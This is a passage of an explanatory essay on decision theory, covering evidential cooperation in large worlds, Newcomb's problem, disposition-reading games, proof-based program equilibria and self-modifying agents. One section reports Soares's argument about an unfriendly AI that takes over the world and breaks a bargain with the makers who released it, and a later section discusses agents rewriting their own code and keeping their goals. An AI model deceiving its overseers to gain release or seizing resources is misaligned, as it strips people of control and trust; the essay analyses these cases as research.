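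| Who receives an adopter's 2 units | A's gain from adopting, before the cost of 1 | When adopting pays |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 other agents equally | 49 × d × 2/999, or about 0.1d | never |
| The other 49 reasoners equally | 49 × d × 2/49 = 2d | if d is above 1/2 |
| Only those who actually adopt | about 2, whatever d is | if anyone else adopts |

If adopters give to everyone, nearly all the money goes to agents who give nothing back, so A loses by adopting even if it correlates perfectly with the other reasoners. If adopters give only to the kind of agent that is likely to adopt, the free riders no longer affect the calculation, and the threshold is 1/2, as in the two-player game.

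The gain in the last row has a different, causal source. If adopters can find out who has adopted and help only them, A's adoption causes them to help A, so a CDT agent would adopt too. Distant agents can't find this out, so the best they can do is help agents of the right kind, whether or not each one has adopted.

The number of reasoners doesn't affect A's gain in the second row. With a billion instead of 50, the gain is still 2d, because each adopter's 2 units are spread more thinly. This seems to conflict with one of Oesterheld's main arguments, that weak correlations can be enough in a large universe because there are so many agents. He points out that if A's cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, A can expect 10 million more cooperators.

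We can reconcile the two by looking at what the agents want. In the example, A cares only about its own account. Ten million extra adopters, each spreading 2 units over a billion accounts, add 0.02 to A's, which is less than the 1 unit A gives up. But suppose that the billion agents have 100 equally common goals, such as reducing suffering, and that each agent values progress toward its goal no matter who makes it. An adopter takes 1 unit away from its own goal and spreads 2 units equally over the other 99. Ten million agents share A's goal. If d is 0.01 throughout, A's adoption goes with about 100,000 more adoptions among them, which take 100,000 units from the goal, and 9.9 million more among everyone else, which each add 2/99 of a unit, for a total of 200,000. Even after A's own sacrifice of 1 unit, its goal gains about 100,000 units.

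Oesterheld's argument from large numbers works for agents who care about what happens everywhere, but not for agents who care only about their own wealth. He requires participants to care about distant parts of the universe.

### Correlating with those who share one's values

The last calculation used the same value of d for every pair of agents. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He is therefore sceptical that ECL should affect what humans and early AIs do, and he thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences.

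Let s be the value of d between A and agents who share its goal, and t the value of d between A and everyone else. A's adoption then loses its goal 10 million × s units and gains it 990 million × t × 2/99, or 20 million × t. So adoption helps A's goal only if t is more than half of s. If adopters could create 100 units for others by giving up 1, as in Oesterheld's example, t would only have to exceed one hundredth of s. In a very large universe, whether adoption helps depends on the ratio between the two correlations, and adding more agents doesn't change that ratio.

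There is good reason to expect s to be larger. Two people who decide alike usually do so because they have similar genes, upbringing or experiences, which also shape what they value. A person's choice before lunch is surely better evidence about their choice after lunch than about the choice of an alien who accepts the same decision theory. Even agents with the same theory may disagree about whether they correlate, if they have seen different evidence or process it differently. This supports a weaker version of the previous section's objection. Agents without a common origin might still correlate, but those with one probably correlate more, and they least need to cooperate because they already want the same things.

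Oesterheld answers that decision theories are compatible with a very wide range of minds, and that an EDT agent can have almost any values. Agents with different goals could therefore reason alike about cooperation. This doesn't establish whether t is nine tenths of s or one thousandth of it, and nobody has found a way to measure t or s.

### People who decide by theory and people who don't

Another doubt concerns people who have no explicit decision theory. Oesterheld accepts that an agent who acts for some reason learns nothing from this about others who don't care about that reason, even when the reason is superrationality. Suppose a player in Hofstadter's game knows that the other 19 make fun of superrationality whenever they get the chance. If the player answers C on superrational grounds, that is no evidence that any of them will.

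A comment on Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ raises a related problem. If someone who used to make decisions much as a stranger does takes up ECL and the stranger doesn't, the change may break the correlation that the person hoped to use. In the example with 1,000 agents, suppose A used to help others out of kindness, and that this had a d of 0.3 with similar acts by 400 of the 950 agents who never think about decision theory. With benefits spread over everyone, A's evidential gain from an act of kindness was 400 × 0.3 × 2/999, or about 0.24. If A now helps only because its theory recommends it, its choice is evidence about at most 49 agents, and the gain can't exceed 0.1. Neither gain outweighs what A gives up by helping, but A has lost more by switching than it could have gained.

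People who accept superrationality don't necessarily correlate with one another either. Someone can find the arguments entirely convincing and still intend to defect against a stranger who is also convinced, because they don't believe the two of them are alike enough. Hofstadter's comparison with long division assumes that the problem has one answer that every rational person will find. If people who accept the same premises disagree about how strongly they correlate, they may reach different answers without making a reasoning mistake.

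### Can an agent learn how strong a correlation is?

Martín Soto argues that such disagreements might never go away, because an agent's estimates of correlation depend on its prior and on habits of reasoning that experience may never correct. He imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who can read each other's source code but can't fully predict what it will do. Alice considers committing to cooperate. Her rules of thumb lead her to predict that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't, but Bob's rules of thumb would have led him to reciprocate. Neither learns of the mistake, because Alice never makes the commitment that would have tested her prediction.

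An agent can observe at most one of the two probabilities that make up d. If it adopts a theory, it might observe how often others adopt it too, but it will never observe what they would have done if it hadn't. An agent that stays as it is can't observe how often others would have adopted the theory if it had. With ECL the agent can't check either probability, since it never observes distant agents.

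Soto considers having agents occasionally cooperate at random. This would expose some of these errors among agents who do meet, but it could also disrupt working arrangements. He is mildly optimistic that very capable agents would come to reason about correlations in similar ways. Leaving other obstacles aside, he estimates a 20% chance that superintelligences fail to coordinate for this reason.

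If Soto is right, an agent could also seem to gain correlates just by adopting a prior on which distant agents closely resemble it. Its d would go up, it would cooperate more, and it would believe it was benefiting from many more correlates than before. But the distant agents would act just as they already did. Since an EDT agent evaluates its options with its own probabilities, it may have no way to tell this apparent correlation from a real one.

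### Replies in defence of ECL

Nguyen and Aldred concede that decision-makers may fall into several clusters, with correlations within each cluster but none between clusters. They reply that the values within one cluster might still roughly represent those of a much wider population, in which case an agent could help its correlates without knowing exactly who they are. This reply doesn't work if DiGiovanni is right, because the members of each cluster would then mostly share the same values.

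Nguyen and Aldred respond to those who think their correlation with any given stranger is tiny by repeating an analogy of Oesterheld's. If a box holds a million balls and each has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, we can be nearly certain that it contains quite a few blue balls. Likewise, an agent with a small chance of correlating with each of very many others can be confident that it correlates with some of them. They add that this requires the chances to be somewhat independent. An agent that thinks it probably correlates with nobody, but has a small chance of correlating with everybody, would be relying on an unlikely outcome.

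Distant agents also face different situations, so it's unclear which act by one would correspond to a given act by another. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem in which the agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents can avoid much of this difficulty by making a more abstract choice. Each would commit, from now on, to do its best for the combined values of everyone with whom it cooperates in this way. Agents with very different options might still be in similar positions when deciding whether to make that commitment.

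On this proposal, adopting the theory is itself the choice that correlates with others' choices. A commenter on the FAQ doubts that this works for humans, because intending to do something is different from making one's future self do it. When a chance to help distant agents comes up, the future self will decide for its own reasons. Its decision will be evidence about others in that concrete situation, but may not be evidence about who made the abstract commitment years before. An agent that could rebuild itself to carry out the commitment wouldn't have this problem, but people can't do that.

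Nguyen and Aldred also write that a civilization enlarges the class of cooperative civilizations by joining it, partly by influencing others to join. A civilization A should expect more adopters if it adopts than if it doesn't. But the civilizations whose joining is correlated with A's are exactly those that were already correlated with A when it was deciding. Adopting therefore gets A more cooperation from its existing correlates but adds no new ones, so it isn't the recruitment that the twins failed to achieve.

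The practical stakes are hard to judge. Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that acting on ECL is worth about as much to him as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in his resources and those of agents who share his values and correlate strongly with him. Nguyen and Aldred also know of unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents' options are enough to make ECL irrelevant. ECL is not currently one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research priorities, according to its *Overview* of work on the subject.

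### Can humans bargain with an unfriendly AI?

Some people hope that accepting the right decision theory would help humanity even if an AI that cared nothing for people had taken over the world. Such an AI would probably run a *logical decision theory*, such as FDT or UDT, and agents that run these theories cooperate with each other in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps it would leave a few stars to people who accept the same theory.

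Nate Soares, who proposed FDT with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that this hope rests on a misunderstanding. An FDT agent cooperates only when the other party's behaviour depends on its own. If someone fills Newcomb's opaque box regardless of what the player will do, the agent takes both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects.

Soares applies this to an AI that wants only paperclips and whose makers will release it if they expect it to give them enough of the universe in return. They look over its code and estimate a 50% chance that it will later give them half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, so they release it. But they can't tell whether it will keep the bargain, so they would have released it just as readily if it were going to break it. Keeping the bargain therefore gains the AI nothing, and breaking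 it gets the AI twice as many paperclips. The AI would have a reason to keep the bargain only if its makers would have refused to release this particular AI if it were going to cheat. People can't make their decision depend on the AI's in this way by endorsing a decision theory. They would have to understand its mind in detail, and Soares suspects that anyone who could do that could solve most of the problem of building a friendly AI instead.

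One reply is that humanity needs very little. A star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources the AI could reach, so even a minute chance that the makers' decision depended on the AI's might justify giving one up. Soares answers that a superintelligence could study its makers closely enough to bring that chance below one in 10²⁴, about the odds of guessing eighty coin tosses in a row. His answer is weaker if the AI's goal has diminishing returns, since the last star system would then be worth little to it. He grants that this would make a small concession easier to get but still expects none.

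Another reply is that third parties could care about the AI's policy towards the helpless. Soares describes a case in which 10% of the opponents an agent expects to meet are rocks that always cooperate. The other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with the rocks. In that population, an FDT agent cooperates with the rocks. Soares doubts that the real population resembles this one, because few powerful agents would be willing to give up so much to protect strangers. If some did, humanity would owe its survival to their compassion, not to its own views on decision theory.

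ECL suggests different partners. In the discussion of the FAQ, Nguyen finds it plausible that humanity should cooperate with other civilizations that have not yet built superintelligent AI and don't know whether theirs will be friendly. Those that end up with friendly AI would devote some of their resources to the values of those that don't. These civilizations face the same decision as humanity at a similar stage, so they are much better candidates for correlates than a paperclip maximizer. The unfriendly AI wouldn't have to concede anything. The people it displaced would get nothing for themselves, but some of what they cared about would exist elsewhere.

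## When does a change of procedure reach predictors and other players?

Some predictors and players examine an agent after it has changed its procedure, unlike a distant civilization or a twin in a sealed room. The change can then affect what they do, so even a CDT agent has a reason to care about it. The size of the effect depends on what they examine.

### A theory that affects the prediction

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models Newcomb's problem with the agent's decision theory as a separate variable. The theory influences the act, and background facts such as age, sex and education influence both the theory and the prediction. The act comes too late to influence the prediction, but the theory can influence it because the predictor may notice the theory's effects on things such as the agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity.

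Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows CDT, everyone takes both boxes. Their average winnings are x + z(1 − c), where c is the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing from an agent who follows CDT. If everyone follows EDT and therefore takes one box, they average z(1 − e), where e is the same probability for an agent who follows EDT. Subtracting the first from the second gives

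EDT's advantage = z(c − e) − x

Sjölander calls the difference c − e, written Δ, the causal effect of the theory on the prediction. So the one-boxing theory does better exactly when Δ is greater than x/z, which is 0.001 with prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He assumes that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone, so the result also holds for FDT.

An EDT agent one-boxes when d is above 0.001, so the two thresholds are equal, but d and Δ can be very different. Suppose half the players are over 40, and 90% of them take one box, while only 10% of the younger players do. A predictor who looks only at age expects the older players to one-box and the younger ones to two-box. She is right 90% of the time, and d is 0.8. But she would make the same predictions if everyone switched to a one-boxing theory, so Δ is 0. The players would average $500,000 if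 they all one-boxed and $501,000 if they all two-boxed.

Sjölander's EDT agents would still one-box here, because they compare the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers in the actual population, which are $900,000 and $101,000. An EDT agent who knew its own age, and that the predictor used only age, would realize that its age screens off the correlation and would take both boxes. So the model is unfair to EDT when agents know more about themselves than they could learn from the population averages.

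Sjölander also considers theories under which an agent chooses at random. Suppose the agent two-boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability q(p). Average winnings are xp + z(1 − q(p)), and Sjölander's condition for the best p, when it lies strictly between 0 and 1, is that the slope of q equals x/z. For example, a predictor might simulate the agent twice and expect two-boxing only if both simulations two-box, so that q(p) = p². The best p is then 0.0005, and the agent earns 25 cents more on average than by always one-boxing. But the condition can also pick out the worst p. If the predictor instead expects two-boxing when either simulation two-boxes, the solution is p = 0.9995, which gives the lowest average winnings.

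### What it means for a theory to do better

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He takes the point of view of a policy-maker who wants the highest average utility and could make a whole population follow a theory, perhaps through education. If agents' beliefs are accurate and the theory affects their utility only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure. EDT can do better in Newcomb's problem because the theory also affects the prediction.

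An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose the predictor can read the theory of one person in a hundred from their face, and that for everyone else her prediction doesn't depend on their theory. Δ is then 0.01, ten times the threshold. Moving the whole population from CDT to EDT gains $9,000 per person on average, but 99 people in every hundred lose $1,000 and the other gains $999,000. Someone who knew their face was unreadable would have no causal reason to switch, whatever the policy-maker preferred.

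Sjölander also assumes in the model that agents act independently, and leaves interactions between them for future work. Without interactions, imposing a theory on everyone has the same average effect as imposing it on one person picked at random. The two effects differ in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two defecting twins gain if both start to cooperate, but a twin who changes alone loses. Measured across the population, the cooperative theory would therefore show a benefit that neither twin could bring about by adopting it alone.

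### Predicting a rule instead of an act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) attributes the prediction to a slightly different cause. In a mechanised causal graph, each variable has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which specifies what the agent would do after each observation it might make. The prediction depends on this rule, so it stays the same if the agent changes its theory but would still act the same way in the problem. Sjölander has to assume this separately.

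The distinction between rules and acts matters most when both boxes are transparent, so the player can see whether the million is there. A player who took one box only when the million was missing would make any prediction of the act false. But a predictor can still predict the rule without contradiction, by working out what the player would do on seeing the million.

In this version, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, because once they can see the million, their choice is no longer evidence of whether it is there. A 99% accurate predictor usually leaves the box empty for such agents, and they average $11,000. An agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million averages $990,010.

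MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by which variable the agent imagines changing and whether it takes its observations into account. A CDT agent imagines changing its act. An *updateless CDT* agent imagines changing its whole rule and evaluates the change as if it had observed nothing. An FDT agent does the same, but imagines the rule changing in everything that computes it.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
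|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An agent that runs updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to its decision rule, but it defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma because the twin doesn't respond to that rule. The twins' shared source code is a common cause of both their rules, so physically changing one twin's rule doesn't change the other's.

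An agent who wants to make both twins cooperate by changing a rule has to imagine the same source code compiling differently than it actually does, in both rooms. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to determine empirically what would follow from such a change. The causal effect of a rule on a predictor is much easier to study. An experimenter could randomly assign different rules to similar agents and record what the predictor does, which would also give an estimate of Δ.

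### Dispositions that other players can see

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player can act as the predictor by seeing what kind of agent they face. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that this gives self-interested people a reason to change their dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for itself given what it expects others to do, so it defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it takes to be constrained maximisers too, and defects against everyone else. If all dispositions were visible, only constrained maximisers would get the benefits of cooperation, because they would cooperate only with each other.

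People are not transparent, but Gauthier thought that they were at least *translucent*, so that others could judge their dispositions better than by guessing. Three probabilities describe how translucent they are and whom they meet:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognize each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect.
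- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and cooperates, while the other defects.

Gauthier scales the payoffs so that defecting against a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. Let m be the value of mutual cooperation and n the value of mutual defection. The expected values of the two dispositions are then

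constrained: n + rp(m − n) − (1 − r)qn

straightforward: n + rq(1 − n)

and becoming a constrained maximiser pays if

p/q > (1 − n)/(m − n) + (1 − r)n / (r(m − n)).

In the game where a player pays 1 to give the other 2, m is 2/3 and n is 1/3 on this scale, and the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognize each other two-thirds of the time and mistake a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one a fifth of the time. Then p/q is 3.33, just above the required 3. In the game's original units, a constrained maximiser averages 0.23 per encounter and a straightforward maximiser averages 0.20.

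With the same powers of recognition, the argument fails if fewer than three people in seven are constrained maximisers. If they make up a tenth of the population, p/q would have to exceed 11 for it to work, and someone who joined them with the same powers would average −0.11 instead of 0.04. Gauthier had claimed in earlier work that having some chance of making agreements was enough to put constrained maximisers ahead. Heath (1996) points out in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that the chance must be good enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. He adds that everyone must know how good everyone else is at detecting dispositions. If A can recognize B but doesn't know whether B can recognize A, A can't tell whether B will cooperate in return.

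Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repairs some details of the argument but concludes that it may apply only to one person entering a population that follows fixed rules. The inequality takes r as given. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on their choices, and a population of straightforward maximisers can easily stay that way, since nobody gains by being the first to change. Someone who believes choices are correlated could reply that A's change is evidence that r is higher than A thought, but Gauthier's argument doesn't rely on that.

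In Gauthier's account, an agent who adopts constrained maximisation gains cooperation, but not necessarily a logical correlate. A constrained maximiser cooperates because of what it believes about the other player's disposition, so it would also cooperate with someone who runs an entirely different procedure but looks like a constrained maximiser.

### Can an agent choose to be transparent?

Such impostors are central to an objection by the economist Ken Binmore, who calls Gauthier's mistake the transparent disposition fallacy in *Playing Fair* (1994). Gauthier's agents must be able to commit themselves to a disposition, and others must be able to see it, but ordinary game theory provides for neither. People can't make themselves readable just by wanting to be. And if some manner or facial expression reliably gets others to cooperate, a person who acquires it and defects gets 2 where an honest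 person gets 1. Such people should become more common until the expression is little evidence of whether someone will cooperate.

On Gauthier's own numbers, with r at 1/2 and p at 2/3, a small rise in q from 0.20 to 0.23 is enough to make his argument fail. He expected constrained maximisers to try to improve their detection, but straightforward maximisers have just as good a reason to improve their disguise, and his inequality doesn't determine which group will gain the advantage. Heath also notes that Gauthier never explains how a person would adopt the new disposition.

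The objection is serious for people, who can't show each other their dispositions directly. It has less force where there is something to inspect, such as a firm's published bylaws or a program's disclosed code. But disclosure helps only if the bylaws or code actually determine what the firm or program does.

### A disposition worth having and an act worth doing

Even if others can see an agent's disposition, the agent may still do better to abandon it when the time comes to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that it's unclear why a player should expect another to carry out an intention, however visible, if the other would benefit from ignoring it.

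Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, separates which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent from what the agent should do. He imagines a man with a ruinous secret, whose blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. People with a reputation for never paying seldom receive such threats, so an engineer might well build an agent that refuses. But this man has already received the threat, and Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay the $1 to escape ruin. A different sort of person would probably not have been blackmailed, but that doesn't help him now.

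Schwarz also doubts that FDT would always win the engineer's contest. Someone might punish FDT agents by offering them worse options than other agents get, and a wise engineer would then build a different kind of agent. FDT agents also consider more than the effects of their own dispositions. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, though nothing he does can affect his father's choice. One commenter replied that the father must have reasoned from his own father's choice, and so on back through the generations, which makes the story incoherent if every choice matches perfectly. Schwarz answered that his examples allow for imperfect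 matches.

An engineer could also get cooperation by changing what the agent wants. Suppose A values each dollar that B receives as much as w dollars of its own. Cooperating is then worth 2w − 1 more to A than defecting, whatever B does, so a CDT agent cooperates if w is above 1/2. An EDT agent needs d to be above 1/2 because it too weighs a fraction of the $2 that a cooperator gives the other player against the $1 that cooperating costs. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent who cares about others for a world like ours. But unlike a constrained maximiser, such an agent also cooperates with people it knows will defect.

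Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, which is how Sjölander compares them. But he thinks theories should be judged by how well they do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. When the agent can see a million dollars in a transparent box, a CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000,000. Sjölander's measure would also count how often each kind of agent finds the box full. An agent that wants to know whether switching theories would change what a predictor does needs a measure like Sjölander's, because Schwarz's holds the contents of the boxes fixed.

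But Schwarz's distinction still matters to an agent that hopes to benefit from being observed. If the agent can reconsider at the last moment and thinks defecting would then be rational, an observer who understands it well will expect it to defect. To win the observer's cooperation, the agent has to give up the ability to reconsider. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids the problem by treating a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, so the player has no separate intention to abandon.

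### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the simplest cooperative program, which dates from the 1980s, CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. It doesn't need to be given its own code, because it can generate a copy to compare (Oesterheld, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022). Two CliqueBots get 1 each. If a player replaces one of them with any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets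 at most 0.

Submitting a different program causes the other program to act differently, so a CDT agent has a reason to submit CliqueBot if it expects the other player to do so. Two players who had nothing in common then have identical programs acting for them. But this match is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect.

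Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that would cooperate despite such differences. Their FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It doesn't simulate the other program, because two programs that simulate each other may never finish. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

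It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each would cooperate only because the other does. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The argument that they cooperate has three steps:

1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of S. So the axioms can prove the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true".
2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, holds that whenever the axioms prove a statement of this form, they also prove S itself.
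3. So a proof of S exists. Both programs find it, and they cooperate.

The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms. This is closer to what believers in logical correlates have in mind than CliqueBot's comparison of texts. A player who switches to FairBot gains cooperation from every FairBot that reads its code, including those written by other people.

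A program's default when it finds no proof matters a great deal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search only for proofs up to a maximum length. DupocBot, the paper's version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. For long enough searches, two CupodBots defect against each other despite their cooperative default, because Löb's theorem now provides a proof of defection.

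When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and others had left this case open, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program, and the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since nothing can exploit DupocBot, CupodBot is the one that cooperates and gets −1. So two programs can have almost the same code and read each other perfectly without both cooperating.

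FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 1 when it could have gotten 2 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a second proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

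However, no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write another that cooperates with everything except X, much as Schwarz's imagined punisher singles out agents who run FDT. Barasz and colleagues also warn that their results don't apply directly to people, and depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps on impossibly long computations.

### How much the other player has to see

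Gauthier's translucent people are partly readable to others, and Tennenholtz's programs are fully readable. Duclaux and colleagues examine the degrees of readability in between by giving each program only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. They make Binmore's objection precise by proving that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes any move the player wants, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize over programs are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. For example, an opponent who tests a program on a few inputs can't deter it from behaving differently on others.

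They also ran simulations with eight programs in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knew exactly which program it faced. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. When the required confidence was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the required confidence was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 if programs learned about each other's behaviour and 0.07 if they learned about each other's code.

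These numbers depend on the choice of programs. The sharpness of the threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, namely how long a proof must be to show that another search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. In either case, a change of procedure can affect other players long before they can read all of it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers a more extreme case, in which players learn only how similar they are.

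### Handing the decision to a shared program

In all these cases, someone has to look at the agent after it changes. But two agents who can't see each other can still become correlates by letting the same program decide for them. Suppose A and B are strangers whose choices are independent, so d is 0. Each is about to play the prisoner's dilemma in a separate room, and each hands the choice to a program F that somebody else published years ago.

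One computation now produces both choices. For someone who doesn't yet know what F will do, seeing A's move reveals B's, and d is 1. Each has therefore gained a logical correlate, by definition. F existed before A and B delegated to it, but it had no influence on either of them. In the terms of MacDermott and colleagues, A's rule and B's rule used to have separate causes, and now F's code is a common cause of both. A and B needed to share only access to F beforehand.

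Whether they benefit depends first on how F decides. If F runs CDT separately for each of them, they do no better than the CDT twins, despite the perfect correlation. They get 1 each if F runs EDT or FDT and knows it is deciding for both.

Even then, delegating may not be worthwhile. If F simply cooperates for anyone who uses it, the decision to delegate is another prisoner's dilemma, in which delegating is the cooperative move. For delegating to be worthwhile, A's choice to delegate would have to raise the probability that B delegates by more than 1/2, as with the choice to adopt a cooperative theory, and nothing about F guarantees that. A and B become correlates only after both have delegated, which is too late to give either of them a reason to delegate.

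A program that checks who has delegated solves this problem. Suppose F cooperates for A and B if both have delegated to it, but if only one has, F defects for that player.

| | B delegates | B keeps its choice and defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **A keeps its choice and defects** | 0 each | 0 each |

If the check is reliable, A never loses by delegating, and gains 1 if B delegates too. A CDT agent would delegate as long as it thought there was some chance that B would, even if it didn't believe that B resembled it. Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer studied such programs, which they called *mediators*.

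Real checks make mistakes. Let b be the probability that B delegates, v the probability that F recognizes that both have delegated, and e the probability that it wrongly concludes this when only one has. Delegating is worth bv − (1 − b)e to A. Keeping its choice and defecting is worth 2be, since F sometimes cooperates for B by mistake. So delegating pays if

v/e > 1 + 1/b

which is Gauthier's inequality again, with F's check taking the place of people's ability to read each other. If F never misses a joint delegation and half of all players delegate, it can wrongly detect one up to a third of the time. If only one player in a hundred delegates, its error rate has to be below 1%.

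A therefore needs to know very little about B's theory, values or upbringing. It does need a rough idea of how likely B is to delegate and how often F makes mistakes, and it has to know that B can't take its choice back. If B could read F's output and then override it, B would defect as soon as F had committed A to cooperating. B needs the same assurance about A. The correlation extends only to the choices that both have handed over, so if A makes its next decision itself, that decision is as independent of B's as it was before.

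## What would a self-modifying agent turn itself into?

An agent that can rewrite its own code could delegate all its later choices at once to any program it can write, rather than just the single choice that two agents delegate to a shared program. The resulting agent is its *successor*. A decision procedure has *reflective stability* if an agent using it would rather keep it than replace it. Because the old procedure chooses the successor, a procedure that ignores some correlations may choose a successor that ignores them too.

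Discussions of successors usually assume that a successor has the same goals as the original agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a formal argument that an agent able to change its goals would keep them. The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goals, can predict how changing its code would affect its behaviour, and has goals that don't themselves favour being changed. It doesn't show that the agent would keep its decision procedure. A CDT agent can keep its goal of making money and still conclude that a different procedure would earn more.

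### Son-of-CDT

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7:00 and will then play Newcomb's problem twice, with different predictors. The early predictor scanned the agent's code at 6:59 and has already prepared her boxes. The late predictor will scan whatever code she finds at 8:00. Both are right 99% of the time. At 7:00 the agent works out what it wants its successor to do in each game:

1. Nothing the agent does at 7:00 can change the early predictor's boxes. If her opaque box is full with probability p, a successor that takes one box gets $1,000,000 × p on average, and a successor that takes both gets $1,000 more. So the agent wants its successor to take both.
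2. The late predictor will scan the successor, so the rewrite affects her prediction. A successor that takes one box gets $990,000 on average, and a successor that takes both gets $11,000. So the agent wants its successor to take one.

The agent writes a successor that follows both instructions, which decision theorists call *son-of-CDT*. But the early predictor could work out from the old code that the agent would write this successor at 7:00 and that it would take both her boxes, so she probably left the opaque one empty. Son-of-CDT averages $11,000 from her and $1,001,000 from the two games together, while an agent that had run FDT from the start would average $1,980,000 from the two games.

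Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the moment when the CDT agent wrote the code has "magical significance" for the successor, and that any further successors keep the same moment. Suppose son-of-CDT gets another chance to rewrite itself at 9:00. An ordinary CDT agent would want to take both boxes from the predictor who scanned it at 8:00, but son-of-CDT doesn't, because it still evaluates its options as they stood at 7:00, before that scan. It also has no reason to start one-boxing for the 6:59 predictor, since at 7:00 it could no longer affect her boxes.

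*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar change in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where a CDT agent can rewrite itself both before and after someone copies it. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the new code and both will do better. If it misses that opportunity, it sees no reason to rewrite itself afterwards, even though its preferences haven't changed, because the rewrite would no longer affect the other copy.

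People could do something similar without editing any code. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) imagines two causal decision theorists who discuss Newcomb's problem and commit to one-boxing, just in case. They extend the commitment to similar problems until they have something much like FDT, without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter replied that they would have only son-of-CDT. They would still take both boxes if the predictor had made her prediction before their conversation, even if she had foreseen how the conversation would end.

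### Would the agent write the exception?

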